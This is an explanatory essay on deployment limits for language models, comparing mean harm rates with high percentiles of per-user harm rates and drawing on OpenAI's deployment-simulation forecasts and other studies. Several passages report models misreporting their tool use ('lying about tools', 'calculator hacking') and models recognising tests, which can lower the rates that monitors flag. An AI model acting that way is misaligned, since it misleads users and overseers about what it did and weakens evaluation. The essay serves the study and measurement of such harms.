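# Setting AI deployment limits by high percentiles of users' harm rates: quantile regression, its rivals and its assumptions

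## Harm rates, percentiles and deployment limits

A language model writes text in reply to prompts, and a small share of that text breaks its developer's rules, for instance by helping with a crime or encouraging a user's delusion. Developers tend to report that share as an average over everything the model writes. An average of one harmful reply in a thousand could mean that every user occasionally gets a harmful reply, or that most users hardly ever get one while a few get one every week.

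Under one proposal for telling such models apart, the developer would estimate a high percentile of users' harm rates, separately for each kind of request and each kind of user, and would release the model only if that percentile stayed below a limit set in advance. The estimate would come from quantile regression, which *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) introduced to economists. No published study appears to have fitted it to users' harm rates, so most of the relevant evidence comes from related problems.

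### How a harm rate is produced

Measuring a harm rate requires prompts, the model's responses to them, a grader and a count of harmful outputs. The grader is the person or model that labels each response as harmful or not under a written policy. A harmful output is a response that the grader labels harmful.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast how often a model would misbehave after release. They drew user messages at random from past ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A second model then labelled the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, using a fixed grading instruction for each. The forecast for each category was the share of all replies labelled as that kind of misbehaviour. After release, the team ran the same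 graders on real traffic to check the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, they had forecast 92.1 replies with disallowed sexual content per 100,000 and found 110.2, or about 0.11%. Unsafe help with self-harm was much rarer, at 3.7 per 100,000.

Each ingredient can change the result, most visibly the prompts. OpenAI also keeps a test set of real prompts that drew bad behaviour from earlier models. On that set, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content 6.7% of the time, about sixty times its rate in ordinary traffic.

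Grading mistakes add to the error in measured harm rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Even small grading errors matter when harm is rare. If one reply in a thousand is harmful, a grader that also flags one in a thousand harmless replies will roughly double the measured rate.

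Finally, the rate depends on whether the denominator is users or messages. In the same publication, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures describe the users' state and don't measure whether the model answered them badly, but they show how much per-user and per-message rates can differ for the same traffic.

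### Outputs, prompts and users

A percentile is defined over a population, which in work on harmful output can be the outputs a model might give to one prompt, the prompts it might receive, or the people who use it.

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one try and compliance on the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. For each request, they generated one response by always choosing the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 more at random. A grading model scored every response from 0 to 1, and the team counted scores of 0.75 or above as harmful. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests on the single try, and at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them over 10,000 tries.

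A yes-or-no grader marks each output as either harmful or not, so a percentile over outputs carries little information. Researchers therefore use the probability that a single output from a fixed prompt is harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and Angell and colleagues call it query-risk.

Each prompt has its own elicitation probability, so it is useful to take percentiles across prompts, as Jones and colleagues do. The 99th percentile roughly indicates the worst prompt to expect among 100, and the 99.99th the worst among 10,000. In their main tests, the prompts were simulated attacks, generated by a language model that the team had told to seek instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. *SHARP* (2026), a study of social harms such as bias, also looks across prompts. It reports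 the average over the worst 5% of them and finds that mean risk understates how badly models do on those prompts.

Small changes in wording can greatly change where a prompt ranks in such a population. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 went from about one in a million to 19%.

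The proposal would set deployment limits by a high percentile of users' harm rates. A user's harm rate is the share of their conversations, over a stated period, that contain a harmful output. Most published work does not concern users, and the closest simple example comes from telecommunications. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes a base station whose users wait less than 30 milliseconds on average, although two of them wait longer. A rule on the 90th percentile of delay would instead guarantee that at least nine in ten users wait less than 30 milliseconds.

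The percentiles over users depend on which users send the risky prompts, as well as on the percentiles over prompts. Suppose that every conversation consists of one prompt, and that 1% of all prompts have an elicitation probability of 10% and the rest have a probability of zero. A user's expected harm rate is then the average elicitation probability of the prompts that user sends. If 1% of every user's prompts are risky, each user has a rate of 0.1%. If the risky prompts all come from the same 1% of users, those users have a rate of 10% and everyone else has a rate of zero, even though the distribution over prompts is the same.

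Published traffic figures don't provide per-user harm rates either. Williams and colleagues sensibly protected privacy by removing account identifiers from the conversations before analysis and reporting only aggregate rates. We therefore can't tell whether the 110 offending replies in each 100,000 went to 110 people or to a handful.

### Mean, quantile, conditional quantile, limit

The mean rate can be either harmful outputs divided by all outputs or the average of users' harm rates, with each user counted once. The two are equal when everyone uses the model equally, but they can differ widely when usage varies. For example, 99 users might have ten conversations each, none of them harmful, while a hundredth user has 1,010 conversations, of which 101 are harmful. The mean rate is then 5.05% across conversations but 0.1% across users.

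A quantile is the value that a given share of a population does not exceed. Koenker, in *Quantile Regression*, his textbook on the method, gives the exact form. Write F(r) for the share of users whose harm rate is r or less. The quantile at level τ (a number between 0 and 1) is then the smallest r for which F(r) is at least τ:

Q(τ) = inf { r : F(r) ≥ τ }

The 99th percentile, the quantile at τ = 0.99, is the smallest rate that at least 99% of users do not exceed. When rates take only a few discrete values, more than one of them may meet this condition, and the percentile is the lowest that does.

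A conditional quantile is a quantile within a group that shares certain features. In the article *Quantile Regression*, Koenker and Hallock (2001) describe quantile regression as a way of expressing such quantiles as functions of observed variables. The proposal uses two sets of variables, the prompt category, such as self-harm or weapons, and the user context, meaning known facts about the user or setting (age band, product, language and how long the person has used the service). The quantity of interest might be the 99th percentile of harm rates among teenage users in conversations about self-harm. Ordinary regression would give the average rate for that group. Koenker's later book, also titled *Quantile Regression*, opens with a complaint by the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey that stopping at such averages leaves the picture incomplete.

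A deployment limit is a figure fixed in advance that a model must stay under to be released or kept in service. A limit on the mean needs one comparison. Under the proposal there would be one comparison for every combination of category and context, with the model passing only if

Q(0.99 | category, context) ≤ limit

holds in each of them.

Benchmarking already uses fixed thresholds on average rates. The industry consortium MLCommons runs a safety test called AILuminate, which has 12,000 private prompts per language across twelve hazard categories and uses a combined set of models to grade responses. Its top grade requires that fewer than 0.1% of responses violate the policy, or fewer than 12 violations if each private prompt gets one response. The grade is not a release rule, and the test covers only single exchanges, so it cannot show how harm rates differ between users.

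Thresholds on quantiles also have a precedent. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) describes a way for developers to choose a model's standing instructions. The developer tests candidate instructions on a validation set, computes a bound on the mean or a quantile of the loss for each, and keeps only those whose bound is below an acceptable level.

### Three models with the same mean

An invented example shows what changes when the limit is set on a percentile instead of the mean. Models A, B and C each have 1,000,000 users, and every user has 100 conversations a month. Each model has a mean harm rate of 0.1%, or 100,000 harmful conversations out of 100 million a month. Because all users have the same number of conversations, the mean over users equals the mean over conversations.

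Under model A, every user has the same harm rate, 0.1%. Under model B, 98% of users have a rate of 0.01% and the other 2% have a rate of 4.51%. Under model C, 99.5% of users have a rate of 0.01% and the other 0.5% have a rate of 18.01%.

| Model | Harmful conversations among low-rate users | Harmful conversations among high-rate users | Mean rate | 99th percentile of user harm rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
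| A | 100,000 (all 1,000,000 users) | none | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| B | 9,800 (980,000 users) | 90,200 (20,000 users) | 0.1% | 4.51% |
| C | 9,950 (995,000 users) | 90,050 (5,000 users) | 0.1% | 0.01% |

These are underlying rates, the shares of users' conversations that would be harmful over a very long run. A user with 100 conversations in a month cannot have an observed rate of 0.01%, because one harmful conversation makes the rate 1%.

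The 99th percentile is the smallest harm rate that at least 99% of users do not exceed. With model A, all users have the same rate, so every percentile is 0.1%. With model B, only 98% of users have a rate of 0.01%, so the 99th percentile is the next rate up, 4.51%. With model C, 99.5% of users have a rate of 0.01%, so the 99th percentile is 0.01%.

A user of model A has a harmful conversation about once every ten months. Most users of B and C would have one less than once every eight years. But 2% of B's users have one about every week, and 0.5% of C's users have eighteen a month.

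All three models would pass a deployment limit of 0.2% on the mean. A limit of 1% on the 99th percentile would stop B but not A, although their means are identical, and the proposal is meant to catch such differences. C would also pass this limit. If a developer ranked the models by their 99th percentiles, C would rank as the safest, with a figure one-tenth of A's, even though its worst-affected users have higher harm rates than those of A or B. The 99th percentile does not depend on how high the rates are among the 1% of users with the highest rates, and all of C's high rates are in that group. At the 99.9th percentile, C's harm rate would be 18.01%, the highest of the three.

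There are four main positions on what should decide a release. Some favour the mean because it tracks the total amount of harm, counting each harmful conversation equally whoever has it. Others favour a high percentile within each category and user group, so that the limit reflects harm to a badly served minority, which an average over everyone dilutes. A third group favours a measure of the whole tail, such as expected shortfall (the average rate among users beyond a chosen percentile), so that the severity of C's worst cases counts as well as their number. A fourth group relies on adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail, because a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not show up in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues concede that their own method has this limitation.

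## The case for the mean rate

A limit on the mean rate is, in effect, a limit on total harm. If a model writes N replies in a month, a share r of them are harmful, and each harmful reply does damage d, then

total harm = N × r × d

If every harmful reply does about the same damage, the model with the lower mean rate does less harm at a given volume of use, whoever receives the harmful replies. That assumption is most plausible when the victims are third parties. A hundred scam emails probably do similar damage whether one user asked for all of them or a hundred users asked for one each. The assumption is less plausible when the user is the victim, because a fiftieth reply encouraging a delusion may do more damage than the first.

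A limit on a percentile can reject one model and allow another that does far more total harm. In the invented example above, model B produces 100,000 harmful conversations a month and fails a limit of 1% on the 99th percentile. A model that gave each of the million users a harm rate of 0.9% would pass that limit while producing 900,000, but it would fail a limit of 0.2% on the mean.

Some harms are worse than others, so a developer may want to give each category its own weight:

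total harm = N × (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)

Mean rates can be added across categories of harm, but percentiles can't. If 30 replies in 100,000 break the rule on self-harm and 50 break the rule on harassment, there are 80 violations per 100,000 replies (a reply that breaks both rules counts twice). Now suppose 0.6% of users have a high harm rate in one category, a different 0.6% have a high rate in another, and all other rates are zero. The 99th percentile is zero in both categories, but the 99th percentile of the combined rate is high because 1.2% of users have a high combined rate.

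The mean is also easier to measure. A grader needs the reply and the conversation that led to it, but not the user's identity. The standard error of a rate r, estimated from n independent replies, is √(r(1 − r)/n). The rate of sexual content in GPT-5.4's traffic is about 110 per 100,000, so a sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 220 violations, and the standard error would be about 7% of the rate. The rate of unsafe help with self-harm is 3.7 per 100,000, so the same sample would contain about seven violations, and the standard error would be 37% of the rate.

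Some outside observers also care most about typical use. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on an OpenAI safety report, the blogger thezvi is not much concerned that determined users can extract hateful statements, so long as hateful outputs are rare in practice.

### Simulating a deployment

A release limit on the mean is only useful if the developer can estimate the mean before release. The best evidence that this is possible comes from the deployment simulation of Williams and colleagues, in which a new model writes replies in past conversations and the graded results serve as forecasts. The team samples uniformly from eligible user messages and runs the new model in a setting as close as possible to the real product. Before the grading, an automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and the team adds any important ones to its list of categories. It freezes the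 forecasts only after these steps, and later compares them with real traffic.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation leaves out how users would respond. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories, 11 covered disallowed content such as harassment, and most of the others covered misleading behaviour such as presenting made-up facts as true. The team used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. If people who misuse the model are more likely to opt out of data sharing, the true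 rates are higher than the measured ones.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test set of prompts that had drawn bad behaviour from earlier models. The other assumed that each rate would be the same as under the previous model.

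The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. The Challenging Prompts cover nine categories of disallowed content, and the model changed three times between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, giving 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these, and the Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were on extremism, where none of the models produced violations in the test, so the predicted change was zero. The simulation's only miss was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. For the 14 smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance, with eight and nine correct.

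Predicting the rates themselves is harder. The team measured each error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller, so a forecast of either double or half the real rate counts as an error of 2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of 1.5. The table shows seven of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

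| Category | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

For their formal tests, the team scored each forecast p by how surprising it made the real count. If K of n real replies broke the rule, the score was

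−[K log p + (n − K) log(1 − p)] / n

with lower scores being better. Their main hypothesis was that the simulation would score better on average than the assumption of no change, and it failed. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Against the Challenging Prompts, it did better in six of nine categories, and its average score was better as well (p = 0.047). The team doesn't treat that second result as confirmatory, because they had corrected a mistake in the baseline after seeing the real rates.

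GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, so the old rate was hard to beat as a prediction. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in eight. In the other nine categories, it came closer in only three. The average score also depends heavily on a few common categories. The simulation did far better than the old rate on lying about tools, where the model misstates or invents a tool's results, but did worse on fabricated facts by a slightly larger margin. A release limit matters most when a new model behaves differently from the old one, so the result for large changes is more relevant, though it is based on few cases.

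The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000 for this behaviour, GPT-5.4 would have passed on its forecast of 1.7 and then exceeded the limit more than threefold. It would have failed if OpenAI had instead assumed no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0.

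To find the cause of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in conversations from its own deployment. This made users' requests the same in the simulation and in reality, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from that environment. The team estimates that the largest error would have been about 2.5 with a perfect environment. They suspect the main fault was that the simulation generated replies through different software from the live product's, and they have since fixed this. Until later forecasts confirm the improvement, a limit on a forecast mean needs a wide margin.

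The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour did better. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. But calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period, so this is limited evidence that the audit would catch others.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those in each group of conventional tests.

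### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot access ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public dataset. Its creators gave people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for consent to publish their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The estimates from WildChat were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate, compared with 50% for guessing.

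*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. About 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In six categories linked to tool use and longer tasks, errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and consists mostly of short chats, so it contains little such use. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to the real one.

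Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply was misaligned, without a fixed policy. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in simulated high-stakes situations, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Either a model's failures in ordinary conversation give some indication of how it behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores also mostly reflect common, minor failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Only the first would justify using a mean over ordinary conversations as a guide to severe harm.

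On this evidence, outsiders can use public conversations to rank models roughly. But a two- or threefold error is too large for checking whether a model meets a fixed limit, unless the model's rate is far from that limit.

### Rates in system cards

OpenAI has begun to publish such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In a pilot described in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it estimated that 99.9534% of replies would not violate its harassment policy, which means 46.6 violations per 100,000. The rate later measured in real traffic was 63.4 per 100,000. The company used the estimates mainly to look for signs that the new model was worse than the old one.

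OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, gave a forecast of 56 harassing replies per 100,000. OpenAI called the forecasting method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. By July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave a forecast of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models.

Most of that drop must come from changes in measurement. OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since April that it could not fairly check the April forecasts against real traffic. When it simulated GPT-5.5 again for the July card, it found no significant difference in harassment between that model and GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet a fixed limit of 20 per 100,000 would have blocked GPT-5.5 in April and passed GPT-5.6 Sol in July. A developer that sets a limit on the mean therefore also has to keep the measurement method fixed, or re-measure the old model each time.

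The July comparison found that sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that disallowed replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the model still met its safety bar for sexual content because the absolute rate was low. It did not give a number for the bar, so readers can't tell how close the model came to it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update, covers disallowed content only on challenging prompts. In conversations with simulated, adversarial users, the share of safe replies on self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. Supporters of the mean can take this as a sign that hard tests exaggerate problems in ordinary use, although unsafe replies on self-harm are so rare that a small trial could easily miss an increase.

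OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks that the company's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Models can also recognise a test without writing it down, so test awareness could still explain Astra's lower rate.

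### Rare failures and heavy users

A sample of ordinary traffic contains few or no rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The once-in-ten-million failure mentioned earlier has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million conversations. If each such failure did a million times the damage of one harassing reply, these failures would add more than 150 times as much to total harm as all the harassment measured in GPT-5.4's traffic. The formula for total harm still holds, but its largest term could be estimated as zero from such a sample. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, and OpenAI presents its simulation as a complement to adversarial testing.

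Uniform sampling of messages also estimates the mean over replies, not the average over users, so a user who sends 200 messages a week counts a hundred times as much as one who sends two. If user i sends nᵢ messages and a share rᵢ of the replies are harmful, the sample estimates

Σ nᵢrᵢ / Σ nᵢ

This message-weighted rate equals the plain average of rᵢ over users plus the ratio of the covariance of nᵢ and rᵢ to the average number of messages per user. It is higher than the plain average if heavy users get harmful replies at a higher rate per message than light users, and lower if they get them at a lower rate. This weighting is correct for estimating total harm because heavy users account for more of the replies.

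Such a sample also cannot show how harm is spread across people, even if the developer keeps account identifiers. Suppose that 100 million people use a service equally and the developer samples 200,000 messages. Only about 200 people would appear in the sample more than once, almost all of them just twice. To estimate harm rates for individual users, the developer would have to sample people first and then grade many conversations from each.

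## The case for a high percentile within each category and user group

A limit on the mean lets small gains for most users offset large losses for a few. Suppose 1% of users have a harm rate of 5% and everyone else has a rate of 0.05%, for an average of about 0.1%. A new model cuts the majority's rate to 0.01% but raises the minority's to 8.9%. The average falls slightly, so the new model looks better on that measure, even though the minority have almost four more harmful conversations in every hundred and everyone else has only one fewer in every 2,500.

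Supporters of a percentile limit think this is a bad tradeoff. How much it matters depends on how much real harm rates vary. If they vary between groups of users, a developer has reason to set a separate limit for each group, but could still base those limits on group averages. It needs a percentile only if rates also vary a lot within a group.

### Harm rates by topic

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, give them value judgements that aren't really their own, or lead them to act in ways that don't fit their values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More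 than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. But the rate of moderate or severe cases varied widely by topic, from about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for healthcare and wellness to below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use. With differences this large, the overall mean could fall just because more people started using Claude for coding.

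The rate also rose with signs that the user was vulnerable, for instance in a mental health crisis. This supports grouping by user context. However, the same model rated both vulnerability and disempowerment potential from the same transcript, so errors in the two ratings may be related.

These figures are rates per conversation. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could only analyse single transcripts, so they couldn't calculate rates for individual users. They mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, which is probably an underestimate because people may not return to report what happened.

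Complaints would be a poor way to find the affected users. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than usual. Anthropic says that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time, and that studying each user's exchanges together could help.

### The same reply to different users

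Advice on fasting that is harmless to a healthy adult may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Two studies tested how much this matters by grading the same replies with and without information about the user.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A grading model scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first without a profile and then with one. Adding the profile lowered the typical score from 5 to 3 for highly vulnerable users, but left it about the same or raised it for users with low vulnerability.

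In a second experiment, the team added up to five personal facts to each question to test whether the models would answer more safely if they knew more about the user. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, but were still about a point lower than when the grader had no profile. The profiles were few and invented, and the team did not check the grading model against expert judgement.

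For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. A grading model scored the replies on the same seven-point scale, and a conversation counted as high-risk if any reply scored 3 or less. Without user profiles, about one in five conversations was high-risk. The share was 40% to 48% for questions about medical conditions and their care, but 8% to 12% for general health information.

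For 5,657 of these conversations, the grader also received a profile built from what the user had revealed in earlier ones. With the profile, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in every country (in India, from 29.3% to 44.4%). The grader changed its rating from low-risk to high-risk for about a quarter of the conversations it had first rated low-risk. The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, from 28–38% to 55–68%.

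The grading instructions account for some of this rise. When the grader had a user's profile, it could take a point off if the user was highly vulnerable and add one if the user had low vulnerability. But at least 12.5% of conversations in each country lost three points or more, which that rule alone can't explain. The rates don't apply to other users, because the donors were paid crowdworkers and the conversations with profiles were riskier than average even when graded without them.

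Models don't reliably adjust their responses even when they have the user's profile. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models a user's profile and a request that would be safe for most people but not for that user, such as a question from someone with depression about dangerous doses of a sleeping pill. On average, the models refused 18.6% of these requests. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%. All of these models are now old.

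These results affect how a developer should measure harm as well as how it should group users. If the grader doesn't know the user's circumstances, it may miss real differences between groups. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, age made almost no difference to risk when the grader had no user profile. With profiles, conversations with users aged 36 or over were 1.46 times as likely to move from low-risk to high-risk as those with users aged 18 to 25. Giving graders such information raises privacy and fairness problems.

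### Differences within a group

There is less evidence that harm is concentrated among a few people within a group. The donated health conversations are among the few published data that link harm to individual users. Depending on the country, 52% to 62% of users had at least one high-risk health conversation, although only about one in five conversations was high-risk.

Those figures are not evidence that harm is concentrated. The median user had five health conversations. If each had an independent 20% chance of being high-risk, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The observed shares are somewhat lower, as they would be if harm were partly concentrated, but the comparison is rough because the number of conversations varied so much between users. The sample is also too small to estimate a 99th percentile reliably. Only 107 users in Pakistan had any health conversations,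 so about one of them would be above it.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) reports that a small number of ChatGPT users account for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. In its summary of the research, OpenAI adds that this is true even among heavy users, and that platform-wide averages may not reveal it. Emotional use isn't harmful in itself, but if the model handles emotional conversations worse than other conversations, this small group will have higher harm rates.

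Research on social media offers an analogy. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies of who sees false and extremist content. Around the 2016 US election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels. The typical user saw less of this material than the averages suggest. Budak and colleagues consider real-world harm most likely among the small groups who see the most of it, so they recommend holding platforms accountable for what those groups are shown.

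The analogy is imperfect because much of the concentration on social media comes from people who seek out extreme content that others have made, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies and can refuse. The studies also count total exposures, which are higher for heavy users, while a user's harm rate is the share of their conversations that are harmful, so someone who uses a chatbot all day could have many harmful conversations and still have an average harm rate.

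### Repeated harm to one person

Harmful conversations may do more damage when one person has many of them than when the same number are spread across many people. Sharma and colleagues argue that a person who acts on distorted beliefs ends up in situations shaped by those beliefs, so repeated instances compound. Budak and colleagues argue that misinformation's effects on attitudes tend to fade quickly, so harm is more likely to build up in the few people who see it often.

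The available measurements mostly cover single conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) simulated vulnerable users talking to chatbots and found that the chatbots' behaviour grew more concerning as the conversations went on, although in some cases it later improved. Sharma and colleagues also saw escalation in most of the patterns they found involving distorted beliefs, but patterns involving value judgements and actions more often stayed steady. Neither study followed users from one conversation to the next. A user's harm rate would miss escalation within a conversation, because it counts a long, worsening conversation only once.

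If damage does compound across conversations, the mean can be seriously misleading. Take the three invented models A, B and C from earlier, which all have a mean rate of 0.1%. Under A, everyone has the same rate, while B concentrates most of the harm in 2% of users and C in 0.5%. Suppose that the damage to a user grows with the square of the number of harmful conversations they have in a month, so that two do four times the damage of one. If a user has n conversations, each with an independent chance p of being harmful, the expected damage is

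np(1 − p) + (np)²

For a million users with 100 conversations each, this totals about 110,000 for A, 503,000 for B and 1,706,000 for C, so C does more than fifteen times as much damage as A.

However, the 99th percentile of all users' rates ranks C as the safest of the three. Compounding is therefore a good reason to care about concentration, but a percentile only helps if the concentrated harm reaches enough people to affect it. Some kinds of harm also don't compound. Once a user has working instructions for a weapon, a second copy adds little, so giving one copy each to two people would be worse than giving two copies to one person.

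### Group limits and the overall percentile

If every group's 99th percentile is within a limit, so is the 99th percentile for all users together. To see why, put each user in exactly one group. Let w_g be group g's share of all users, and F_g(r) the share of that group whose harm rate is r or less. For all users together, the share is the weighted average

F(r) = Σ w_g F_g(r)

If every group's 99th percentile is at or below a limit L, then F_g(L) is at least 0.99 in every group. The weights add up to 1, so

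F(L) = Σ w_g F_g(L) ≥ 0.99 × Σ w_g = 0.99

At least 99% of all users therefore have rates no higher than L, which means that the overall 99th percentile is within the limit.

The reverse isn't true. An overall limit allows 1% of all users to have rates above L, and they could all belong to the same group. If a group makes up a share w of all users, up to 1%/w of its members could have rates above L.

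| Group's share of all users | Most of the group that can exceed the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% or less | 100% |

Everyone in a group that makes up 0.5% of users could therefore have a harm rate above the limit. Model C's 5,000 badly served users are 0.5% of the total. If all 5,000 were teenagers writing in one language, and the developer set a separate limit for that group, C would probably fail it. If they were spread evenly, making up 0.5% of every group, C would pass every limit. Separate limits only help when what the developer knows about users helps predict who has a high harm rate.

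The proof also doesn't apply to prompt categories, because the same person can ask about both self-harm and weapons. If a developer sorts conversations into twelve categories, each with its own limit on the 99th percentile, up to 1% of users could exceed the limit in each category. In the worst case these would all be different people, so the limits guarantee only that at least 88% of users are within the limit in every category. To guarantee 99%, the developer would need to apply each limit to about the 99.92nd percentile.

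### Guaranteeing a percentile from a sample

A developer that samples users can bound a group's 99th percentile, though it can't know it exactly. Suppose that more than 1% of the group's users have harm rates above the limit. The chance that n randomly chosen users are all within the limit is then less than 0.99ⁿ, which is below 5% when n is 299. So if 299 sampled users are all within the limit, the developer can be 95% confident that the group's 99th percentile is too. For 95% confidence about 100 groups at once, a simple correction requires 99.95% confidence about each, which takes 757 users per group. These sample sizes assume that the developer knows each user's rate exactly, and larger samples are needed if any sampled user exceeds the limit. Quantile regression could reduce the number of users needed by sharing information between groups, though without the same guarantee.

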